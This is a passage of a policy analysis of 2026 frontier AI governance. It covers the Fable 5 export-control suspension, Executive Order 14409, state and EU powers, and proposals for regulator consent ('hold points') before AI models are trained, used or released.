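The first argument for strictness is that repairs are slow. An attacker has to find a flaw and then turn it into a working attack. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concludes from public tests that Mythos Preview was a major advance in turning flaws into attacks. Wider access while thousands of reported flaws remain open could let less skilled attackers exploit them. Delay also does less harm than a mistake if the developer can't undo the step, as with published weights.

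Restrictions also keep the model from defenders. Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks told Help Net Security in June that giving a capability to only 200 organisations "barely moves the needle". Anthropic itself expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will need the most advanced tools. Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the safeguards removed, according to TechCrunch reporting relayed by The Vanguard USA.

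Restricted access also affects competition. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) points out that AI companies now help decide which defenders get the best tools, so a security firm outside a programme may lose business to a rival inside it. Public criteria and a right of appeal would reduce this problem, whether a company or a regulator chose who got access. Independent researchers also need access to check developers' claims, and a consent could reserve places for them.

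A hold point that applied only above a tested level of danger would leave open-weight models without dangerous capabilities alone, so openness is a weaker objection to it than to a broader rule. In July many technology companies signed a letter supporting open-weight models. In *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban*, Constantin (2026) noted that Anthropic was the only major AI laboratory that had not signed. But in *Our position on open-weights models*, Amodei (2026) replied that Anthropic had never advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

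How long a hold remains useful depends on how soon other developers have similar models. In June Anthropic expected many companies to have models like Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and warned that some might release them without adequate safeguards. If that is right, a hold on Anthropic's model gives defenders only a limited head start, which helps only if they can use the model's findings in the meantime. This favours giving software maintainers scans and patches early, with help to apply them, while keeping direct access narrower and the weights private for longest.

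## What powers to hold back an AI model exist today?

As of December 2026, no authority in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom has a standing power to make developers wait for consent at any of the four stages. Governments hold back frontier models mainly by making requests or by using laws written for other purposes. In April 2026, for example, the White House opposed wider access to Mythos, and Anthropic complied, although the government's legal authority was doubtful.

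Weaker powers are more common. California requires developers to publish safety documents and report incidents. Six companies have promised the White House they will hire outside auditors. CAISI and AISI test models before release, by agreement with the developers. The European Commission can order a developer to withdraw a model. In June, the US Commerce Department used export controls to much the same effect.

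| Stage | Can an authority withhold consent? | What exists instead |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | No | Developers must notify the European Commission of very large models |
| Internal use | No, though for two weeks in June Anthropic's foreign employees needed a US export licence to use two models | Developers send California summaries of the risks |
| External release | Not in the US, EU or UK as a standing power; China reviews public services before launch | Voluntary US previews, and EU orders to restrict or withdraw a model |
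| Expanded access | Not as a standing power, though the US briefly controlled who could use Mythos 5 | Informal US requests, and the same EU orders |

China comes closest to requiring consent. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and file details of its algorithms. In practice, officials examine the service before it can launch. They focus more on its output, including political content, than on abilities such as hacking. The rules don't apply to a model that a company trains and uses without offering it to the Chinese public.

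### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June, gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for examining new models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability. Developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". They can also work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model to protect important computer systems.

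The order places this review before the first trusted partners get the model, although a legal commentary on Mondaq (2026) describes it as a review before public release. The earlier timing is sensible because few outsiders could yet have misused the model. But the order creates at most a waiting period. It does not require the developer to wait for a favourable result, and a developer can decline to take part. The order also rules out using the framework as the basis for any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

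Its tests cover only hacking, so they would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other possible gaps, including developers that refuse to take part and reviews too short to reveal the risks. It also warns that storing sensitive details of many models in federal systems could attract attackers. The order relies on existing budgets, so it is unclear how the agencies will pay for some of the work.

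On 3 August the White House announced that the framework was complete. It would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start using them, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework may not have been final, since Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others met officials the next day to review the current draft.

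The benchmarks and thresholds are classified. The Next Web reports that the White House chose to keep the framework private even though it is unclassified. On 9 September, in a letter released by the advocacy group ARI (2026), a coalition of advocates asked the president to publish it. The White House had not done so a day later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

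Some secrecy is reasonable, because publishing a detailed hacking test could help attackers or let a developer train its model to get a particular score. But De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, points out that export rules have long published thresholds, such as the length of an encryption key, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. She wants developers to be able to predict before a training run ends whether the government will review the model. She also finds no explanation of when the 30 days begin, what would justify an extension or what happens when they run out. Without those details, a developer can't plan a release around the review, and outsiders can't tell whether officials have followed their own procedure.

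### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Before the launch, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June, at 5.21 p.m. Washington time, the company received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick.

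The letter forbade Anthropic to give any foreign national access to either model without a licence from the Commerce Department. The restriction covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times (2026), which relays a copy of the letter seen by Bloomberg.

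The law firm Spencer Fane's analysis, *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), and the commentary on Mondaq both report that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The deadline would have been shortly before 7 p.m. that day. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

An export licence permits a particular transfer, so despite its name it is more like a nuclear consent than a nuclear site licence. Commerce in effect created a consent requirement for two named models three days after their release.

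The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed some of Fable's safeguards. But Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* quotes an official who told Axios that the restrictions should stay until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Anthropic could repair a classifier but not the government's systems, so it had no clear way to know what would end the suspension.

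The same official said the administration had tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. If that is right, officials wanted to block the model before its release but had no power to withhold consent, so they waited until it was on sale and used a power designed for exports. With a hold point, they would have had the same argument with Anthropic before any customer depended on the model.

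Anthropic complied but disputed the decision. It said the government had provided only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass, and that applying the same standard to every company would essentially halt new frontier releases. The second claim is plausible, since no developer has built safeguards that can't be bypassed, but Anthropic had a strong commercial interest in making it. Without the government's reasons, outsiders could not tell whether officials had other evidence.

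### What ended it, and after how long

On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). It exempted no one from the requirement for Fable 5. Some American organisations therefore regained access to Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards than Fable 5, while the public still had no access to Fable 5.

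Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users on 1 July, so sources differ on how long the suspension lasted. Counting from 12 June, Spencer Fane gives 18 days, until the controls ended, and De Mooy gives 19, until customers could use Fable 5 again. Mythos 5 had started to return after 14 days.

Besides training the new classifier, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, assign technical staff to help the testers, report significant bypasses quickly, and set aside computing power for government research. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that Commerce dropped the licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments. The president had described early access as voluntary four weeks earlier.

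In a brief public explanation on X, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). He was apparently not using the word in its technical sense, and neither he nor Anthropic published a test result the model had to achieve. The repaired classifier and the commitments probably both mattered, but the next developer in this position will not know how extensive its own repairs and commitments need to be.

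### Was the order legal?

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which notifies a single company that it now needs a licence to export something it could previously export without one. The letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, yet it restricted foreigners of every nationality. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter also didn't explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible.

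The larger doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export at all. A user of Fable sends a question and receives an answer without seeing the weights. According to Mayer Brown, Commerce had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. Congress was also considering a bill to let Commerce regulate remote access, which suggests that the bill's supporters thought the department lacked that power.

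The government's best reply is probably that access to a model may transfer technology, because a foreign laboratory could use that access to distill the model. The Harvard Law Review essay finds that existing rules count against this argument. The rules do not treat showing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though programmers can sometimes reconstruct source code from such a program.

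Members of Congress had trouble finding out what Commerce had done. In a letter of 18 June, released by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), House members pieced together the legal basis from public accounts and conversations with experts. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, later told a House committee that other agencies had not formally reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

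### GPT-5.6 and the White House Accord

OpenAI agreed to a slower release without receiving such a letter. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's second letter to Anthropic, OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 would go first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. It had shown officials what the model could do, and they had asked for the limit. In a statement quoted by Mayer Brown, the company called the restriction a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". The limited release lasted about two weeks, according to De Mooy, who counts roughly 100 organisations with approved access and finds no published criteria for choosing them.

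OpenAI could legally have refused. But the government had just taken a competitor's best model off the market, so the request carried more weight than it would have in May. ONR's informal permissions work in a similar way, but the formal powers behind them have a clear legal basis, whereas the American government was relying on a power that courts might reject.

The government's other agreements with developers cover testing. In May the government signed new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). Earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it access to major models before and after release. CAISI can tell a developer that a model looks dangerous, but it can't stop the release.

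On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments on controls and audits. Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026) suggests that such commitments can still shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A court might ask why a developer skipped an audit that its competitors had arranged.

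Officials and the signatories agreed on dates at a meeting on 3 December. Each company is to set up an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the same date, each should announce a process for checking that its models don't enter other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards should be in place by 31 January 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then. If an auditor finds a model unsafe, the company still decides whether to release it.

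The administration also has a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, which began work in October. It has told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The task force's own report is due within 120 days, or by about February 2027.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must write, publish and follow a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish a report that summarises their assessment of catastrophic risks and any part outside evaluators played. They must normally report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's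 attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The developer may publish its report at the same time as it releases the model, so the state has no chance to object first. Unlike many rules, the law also covers internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own use of models, usually every three months. But a developer could start using a model in January and send its summary in March.

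*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies ways to check their claims. One aim is to collect evidence for later laws, because acting too early may entrench poor rules and waiting may leave people exposed to serious risks. This is a reasonable purpose for a first law. A future regulator could also use the reports to learn which tests and incidents matter most when deciding whether to consent.

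New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws, the RAISE Act and SB 315. The RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers. These disclosure and audit duties can expose a developer that breaks its promises, and the threat of a penalty may make it more careful. But a developer doesn't need a favourable audit before its next release, and it can comply fully with its own safety framework even if that framework sets a low standard.

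### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The European Commission has the strongest standing powers of the three. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Under Article 92, its AI Office can evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and can demand access to the model and its source code. It can use these powers to check compliance when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a risk serious enough to affect the whole Union.

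Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability, or withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses can be fined up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's $1 million per violation.

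These powers let regulators direct developers, but they do not require developers to get consent first. A developer can put a new model on the European market without asking the Commission. If officials are short of staff, or need three months to evaluate the model, it stays on sale in the meantime. Under a consent rule, the developer would have to wait those three months before releasing it.

The Act also applies mainly to models that reach the market. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has used, or will use, more than 10^25 calculations in training, but it doesn't have to stop training. Research and testing before a model goes on the market are largely exempt, and the break-in at Hugging Face happened during that kind of work.

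The EU will also require checks before certain high-risk AI products, such as software for sorting job applications, go on sale, but it has postponed that requirement until December 2027. Companies will carry out most of these checks themselves, and the checks will concern the product's intended use. The requirement would not stop a developer from releasing a general-purpose model with dangerous hacking abilities.

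The United Kingdom's AISI is one of the most experienced government testing bodies, but it has no frontier AI law to enforce. It examines models because developers give it access, and it can't keep a model off the market. Before the 2024 election, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but by September 2026 its government had not introduced a bill. A British AI developer can therefore train or release a frontier model without anyone's consent of the kind a nuclear operator needs from ONR to load fuel into a reactor.

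### The Fable 5 order and a nuclear consent

ONR's decision on Hinkley Point B's Reactor 4, an agreement with the effect of a consent, makes a useful comparison with the Fable order.

| Point | Hinkley Point B | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Licence conditions, assessment principles and the ALARP test | None for when a model is too dangerous to sell |
| Timing | Decision before the deadline, about four months after the proposal | Order three days after release, with about 90 minutes to comply |
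| Evidence | The operator's case, with samples checked by specialists | A report of one bypass; Anthropic says officials gave it only verbal evidence |
| Reasons given | A published report of the inspector's reasoning | Legal provisions, with no explanation of the danger |
| Route of appeal | Judicial review | Negotiation, or a lawsuit on narrow grounds |

The comparison is slightly unfair on timing. Commerce believed the danger was urgent, and a regulator in that position can't spend four months on an assessment. ONR can also order an immediate shutdown. But urgency doesn't explain the other differences. Commerce could have published criteria before June and given written reasons within a few days of the order, leaving out any classified details.

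The two decisions also placed the burden of proof differently. The operator of Hinkley Point B knew beforehand that it had to show the extra risk was as low as reasonably practicable, whereas Anthropic had to satisfy the government after the event without knowing the standard.

The routes of appeal are limited in both cases. In judicial review, a British court considers whether ONR acted lawfully and fairly, but doesn't repeat the safety assessment. American export law exempts most decisions from the usual procedure for judicial review, so a challenger generally has to argue that officials exceeded their authority or violated the Constitution. Anthropic did not bring a challenge. It was already in court with the government over a separate decision to label it a supply-chain risk, and it needed officials' goodwill to get its models back.

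One of its customers, the legal technology company Legion, did sue. Legion had employees in Canada who had lost access to Fable, and on 23 June it asked a federal court to cancel the order. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may never decide whether the letter was lawful. Commerce could send a similar letter to another developer.

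## Who should give consent, and what happens if no answer comes in time?

If the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) had not answered by 24 May 2021, the operator of Hinkley Point B would have had to shut down Reactor 4. A law on AI hold points would also have to specify who decides and what a developer may do if the decision is late.

### Four possible holders of the power

| Who decides | What it knows | What it gains from a yes | What it gains from a no | Who can overrule it |
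|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer's board | Anything the company has recorded | Revenue and a lead over competitors | A reputation for care and a lower risk of lawsuits | Shareholders, and courts once harm has occurred |
| Laboratories under a shared standard | Their own models well, each other's poorly | Leniency when their own turn comes | A competitor's delay | Nobody, unless the agreement names an arbiter |
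| Licensed private assessors | What the developer shows them, and what they have seen elsewhere | More work from the developer | A reputation for rigour | The agency that licenses them |
| A public regulator | What it can demand, and classified intelligence | Goodwill from industry and from ministers who want growth | Protection from blame for a disaster | Courts, ministers and the legislature |

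David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI who now co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, would leave safety to the developers, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In a September post quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), he told Anthropic and OpenAI to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them. He argued that the two companies set the pace of the field and needed nobody's permission. He thought the risk of lawsuits and customers' preferences already gave them good reason to be careful.

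Investors may resist delays less than people assume. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day it announced its six-week delay, WPXI reported, although The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes the rise as a rebound after a fall the week before. Lawsuits only weakly deter the worst outcomes, because a company can't pay more than it owns. A developer worth $500 billion that caused $5 trillion of harm would pay at most a tenth of it. Staff may also disagree with the board, which can overrule them without telling anyone outside the company. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) relays reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their companies can no longer safely release their most powerful internal models.

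Laboratories could instead agree on a standard and hold each other to it. OpenAI's November proposal for capability thresholds relies on such an agreement, and Diario TI notes that the proposal gives governments no specific role. Amodei objects that a single company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to endanger the public, as reported in InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Competition law is another difficulty. In September Amodei wrote that it would help if the government would "mediate or at least enable" talks between developers. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) takes this as an admission that such talks might otherwise be illegal. Even with a legal exemption, each laboratory would be judging a competitor's product.

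Private assessors who work with several developers can compare them, which no board can do. But if the developers pay them, an assessor that often refuses consent may lose customers. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in the House in July, would use licensed assessors but would not let them block a model. An assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to tell the commerce secretary, who could then suspend or restrict the model. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, points out that the bill never requires anyone to decide before release whether a model should be blocked.

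A public regulator can demand documents and consult intelligence agencies. Unlike a developer, though, it has more incentive to withhold consent than to give it. The public will blame officials for approving a model that does great harm, but few people will notice the benefits lost when officials hold back a safe one. The regulator will therefore tend to be cautious or slow unless the law or a minister counteracts this incentive.

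### The main American proposals

The idea of licensing frontier AI is older than the models that now worry governments. In July 2023 Anderljung and co-authors, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. It called for safety standards, registration and reporting, and ways to make developers comply, and considered licences for frontier models as one option. The 2026 proposals differ mainly in who could refuse permission.

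Under a framework OpenAI published on 2 June, developers would not need anyone's consent to release a model. Khan (2026) comments on it line by line for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in a piece with the same title, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*. Congress would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once CAISI had the staff. CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not approve or block a release. The developer would publish the findings and its response, then decide for itself whether to release the model. If CAISI missed its deadline for lack of people or equipment, the developer could release the model without penalty.

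Khan thinks that disclosure combined with liability afterwards is workable for most risks. For catastrophic risks, she considers it the weakest point in the design because neither can undo the harm. OpenAI wants federal law to replace state laws on the same risks, and she also objects that Congress could override California's law years before CAISI had the methods to take over.

Sexton wants mandatory vetting, with no public release for a model that fails. Decisions to block or release a model would be time-limited and as reversible as possible, and trusted defenders of critical infrastructure would get access first. He leaves open whether CAISI or licensed assessors should do the vetting. He denies wanting to give the government a standing veto, which he says it already has in practice. His rule would still be a veto, because it blocks the release of failed models, but its use would depend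 on published evidence rather than a developer's relationship with the White House.

The advocacy group ARI proposes a process that would include the courts. Its *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* covers developers that use at least 10^26 calculations for a model and spend at least $100 million a year on training. Each developer would write a safety framework that met binding federal standards and stated the conditions for stopping development or deployment. Government examiners would check whether the framework was good enough and whether the developer followed it. If the examiners and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further development or deployment would halt until they resolved the dispute.

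For dangers not foreseen in the standards, ARI would let named senior officials order an immediate halt. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government petitioned a court, which would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm to uphold it. ARI's plan creates something close to a hold point when there is a dispute, but a developer whose safeguards nobody has challenged can proceed without asking for consent.

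Amodei's November principles go furthest of the four because they would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release, after tests by public agencies or licensed testers. Federal law would set a minimum that states could exceed in many areas, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). OpenAI's June framework would instead override state laws. Under Amodei's principles, developers would remain liable for harm caused by their own carelessness even if they had followed every rule, which addresses Townhall's complaint that his September essay ignored liability.

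Governments can have both liability and approval, though Sacks treats liability as an alternative to approval. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) notes that Europe's strict product liability rules start on 9 December. The European Commission can already order a model's withdrawal.

### Embedded evaluators

In September Amodei promised embedded evaluators "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops". Anthropic's reports on its models already run to hundreds of pages, but he conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Brittney Ball's *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (2026) quotes this remark with approval. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that under his plan for legislation, evaluators would check on site how well the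 company followed its safety rules.

Evaluators who watch a model's training could make consent faster and better informed. A regulator that receives a safety case with no prior knowledge of the company has to spend weeks learning how the model was trained. The evaluators could tell the regulator which tests the developer had repeated until it got a good result, or which employees had objected. METR's staff at Anthropic and Apollo's at OpenAI have done or begun this kind of work, but under agreements the developers could decline to renew.

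Sacks doubts that METR is independent, calling it "intertwined with Anthropic’s investors and staff". The Townhall column adds that some of Anthropic's early investors also fund AI safety groups. In METR's favour, it takes no payment from developers and has publicly disputed one of Anthropic's reports. But shared friends and donors can still affect which questions an evaluator thinks to ask.

ARI has a better answer to this objection. It would have government examiners supervise developers on a standing basis, as the Federal Reserve supervises the largest American banks. It would rotate examiners between developers and restrict their moves to and from jobs at the companies they examine. If private assessors joined later, developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, and no developer could provide more than a set share of an assessor's revenue. Government examiners would be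 harder to portray as Anthropic's friends than METR is, but the government would have to recruit them.

### Can a regulator hire enough experts?

CAISI has a budget of $15 million. Sexton considers that too small for systematic testing and wants at least $100 million a year. Khan thinks the computing power for tests would be fairly cheap, and the hard part would be competing with industry pay and setting up secure computers for classified work. Most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for the companies that make them. She therefore expects people to move back and forth between government and those companies, and wants cooling-off periods and rules that keep officials out of decisions about former employers.

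Khan also questions the need for private assessors. Governments usually license them when there are too many assessments for officials to do, but there are only about five frontier developers. Hold points would weaken that argument, because each model would need several decisions.

If five developers each make three important models a year, and each model passes through four stages, the regulator has 60 decisions to make. A team of ten specialists that takes six weeks over each decision can make eight in a 48-week working year, so the regulator needs eight teams. At $500,000 per specialist, including equipment and overheads, that costs $40 million. The present $15 million would pay for three teams, which could make 24 decisions, even if CAISI did nothing else. These figures are hypothetical, but they suggest that $100 million would be enough if the regulator could find the 80 people.

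### When the deadline passes

If silence meant consent, this regulator would let 36 of the 60 requests through without examining them. It could at least choose the 24 it examined, picking those that worried it most. But developers could prevent that by all applying in the same month, or by answering questions slowly until time ran out. A government that disliked the law could also disable it by cutting the regulator's budget, without asking the legislature to repeal it. Khan criticizes OpenAI's framework for binding developers least when CAISI has the least capacity.

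If silence meant refusal, 36 requests would still be waiting at the end of the first year, enough to occupy three teams for a year and a half. Sacks has this kind of backlog in mind when he calls pre-release approval a "DMV for AI", after the US offices where drivers queue for licences. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) quotes his prediction that models would be held up waiting for tests and that China would win as a result. A regulator that can refuse by doing nothing also never has to give reasons, so a developer has little to appeal against.

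ONR's consents work this way. British operators can accept this partly because there are few large projects and the two sides agree in advance when each report is due. AI developers work to much shorter schedules. Some of their changes, such as a filter that blocks a newly discovered attack, also make a model safer. Developers should be able to make those changes at once and report them afterwards.

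A law could avoid both extremes with a fixed deadline, for example 45 days from a complete application. The count would pause only while the regulator was waiting for evidence from the developer. The regulator could extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days, if it gave written reasons such as a failed test or a new incident. It would also have to publish how often it had extended a deadline because it lacked staff, so that legislators could see whether they were underfunding it.

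Khan prefers a time-limited extension over automatic permission. But the law must still set a default for when the extension runs out. The sensible default depends on whether a wrong decision can be reversed, so it can differ between stages. The table shows one possible arrangement.

| Stage | What silence would permit | What would stay on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Scale-up | Pre-training as far as the first checkpoint, on a secure cluster | The rest of the run, and any training with tools |
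| Internal use | Tests with simulated tools | Real tools, and use in AI research |
| External release | Release to a few vetted organisations | General release |
| Expanded access | More users in a group that already has access | New tools, weaker safeguards and published weights |

The developer can stop any step in the middle column. A backlog would slow developers' work but not halt it, and an overworked regulator could not accidentally allow a developer to publish dangerous weights. Some work would still proceed unexamined, so the developer would have to meet basic security requirements before the default applied.

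Courts may also fail to rule in time on ARI's emergency orders. Once the government has petitioned to extend an order, the order stays in force while the court considers the petition, but lapses after a fixed period if there is no ruling. This protects a developer from being stopped indefinitely on evidence that no judge has tested, but it could also allow a dangerous model back into use because the court was slow.

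### Appeals

Freedom Bunker's *David Sacks Sounds Alarm Over Democrats’ Most Terrifying Censorship Plan Yet* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that senators from both parties were negotiating a bill before the November elections that would let the government block certain unsafe models and let companies challenge the decision in federal court. The company would have to begin the case, whereas under ARI's emergency procedure the government would have to. This difference matters when a model stays competitive for only a few months, because delay mostly hurts whoever has to sue.

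Judges are well placed to decide whether officials followed the law, but not whether 3,000 test runs were enough. A developer could therefore take technical disputes first to a small panel of independent specialists, which would have two weeks to answer, and go to court only over questions of law. If only developers could appeal, the regulator would have a reason to favour consent, because only a refusal could end in court. Publishing its own inspectors' dissenting opinions would partly offset this bias.

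American lawmakers would also have to draft the consent power carefully. *Governing AI R&D* (2025) examines legal challenges based on administrative law, the First Amendment's protection of speech, and the Fourteenth Amendment's requirement that states provide due process and equal protection. It concludes that effective regulation is possible if legislators plan for these challenges. Stating the grounds for refusal in the statute would help with several of them, and developers would know what they had to prove.

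### Concentrated power and political misuse

The policy writer Dean Ball, who helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposes licensing for two reasons. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, he doubts that any single body could deal with the full range of risks from a general-purpose technology. He also thinks licensing concentrates too much power, and that both the industry and its opponents would put pressure on whoever held it. He prefers mandatory transparency, government tests for national security risks, and a network of private organisations that verify developers' claims.

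A consent regulator could judge a short list of risks rather than everything a model might do. ARI limits its standards to five: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, hacking, automated AI research, harmful manipulation, and models that act outside human control. Employment law would still cover software for sorting job applications. Even this narrower job would be hard, since Khan finds no accepted way to measure either loss of control or recursive self-improvement.

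The government already has much of the concentrated power that worries Ball. After the Fable 5 order, the left-leaning Center for American Progress called the American system "de facto licensing". The libertarian Cato Institute complained of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 that "no one knows what made them too dangerous to release". Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) presents a choice between trusting companies with huge commercial incentives and accepting secretive decisions by governments. A statute with published criteria would reduce the secrecy, but it would also last longer than an improvised policy, which a new president can drop. ARI's plan would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it, which is a reasonable precaution.

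Power could also be divided. Ball's private verifiers could report whether the evidence met the standard, an official could grant or refuse consent, and a court could review the decision. None of them could then block a model for long without the others noticing.

Sacks fears that officials would use approval to control what models say. "You can't get a model released unless you address their concerns," he said in November, and he expected those concerns to include misinformation and dissenting opinions. China's reviewers do examine political content before a service launches, so the fear has some basis. The usual reply is that the law would allow refusal only on named safety grounds, which works if those grounds are narrow. ARI's fourth risk, which covers "large-scale influence operations", may be too broad, because an administration could interpret those words to include its opponents'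 campaigning. A legislature worried about censorship should probably leave that risk out of any power to refuse consent and deal with foreign influence through other laws.

Sexton similarly warns that any administration could use control over releases for reasons unrelated to safety. Routing decisions through private assessors might shield them from the White House, but the FRONTIER Act would leave the final decision with a cabinet secretary, so this would offer little protection. A regulator whose head the president could not easily fire would be better protected, though American courts might not uphold that arrangement.

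### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. Sacks makes this charge against Amodei's November plan in a post that VandeHei and Allen quote, arguing that testing and audits are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He says such requirements would not work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. VandeHei and Allen reply that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially those that people can download and alter. Their reply supports part of his point, because small companies would bear the costs if small models needed consent.

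A threshold is a better answer. Amodei's principles apply to developers at or near the frontier, and ARI's plan to those spending at least $100 million a year on training, so a company that adapts a small model for a bank would not need consent. A start-up that reaches the threshold would still face the problem, and Khan compares the evaluation and audit requirements to a tollbooth. If consents cost $5 million a year, they would take 5 per cent of a $100 million training budget but only 0.05 per cent of a $10 billion one. Charging in proportion to spending, or funding the regulator's work from taxes, would reduce large developers' advantage, though applicants would still have to cover their own staff costs.

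The Townhall column cites the precedent of the Civil Aeronautics Board, which once decided which routes American airlines could fly and never approved a new major carrier in 40 years. The Board also controlled fares, so keeping competitors out was close to its main job. A safety regulator would have no authority over prices or the number of companies, but it could have a similar effect by writing standards that only existing developers knew how to meet. The column argues that Meta, whose open models trail the best closed ones by about four months, has the most to lose. A rule that held back the release of weights would hurt Meta more than Anthropic, whatever Anthropic's reasons for supporting it.

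Khan worries most about who writes the tests. Under OpenAI's framework, CAISI would develop its measurements of recursive self-improvement with developers and rely partly on figures they supplied. If developers' preferences shaped what counted as dangerous, they would influence every later decision, even if the law were neutral and officials were honest. Khan accepts that CAISI needs industry's knowledge, but she wants the methods published and checked by independent researchers, and she wants CAISI to decide the final version. Some tests would have to stay secret, so outside researchers with security clearance would have to check those.

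## How much delay would hold points impose?

Even a regulator with enough staff and a firm deadline would delay a developer somewhat. The developer may need extra weeks to prepare its evidence. It then waits for a decision and, if refused, has to fix the problem and apply again.

Only time that holds up the model itself should count as delay. A developer loses no time by writing its safety case while engineers are still building the computing cluster. A review also adds no delay during time when the developer would have held the model back anyway. Anthropic, for example, chose to put off its next pre-training run by at least six weeks, or 42 days. If it had also needed a 45-day review that began on the same day as the pause, the review would have added at most three days.

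### Adding up the stages

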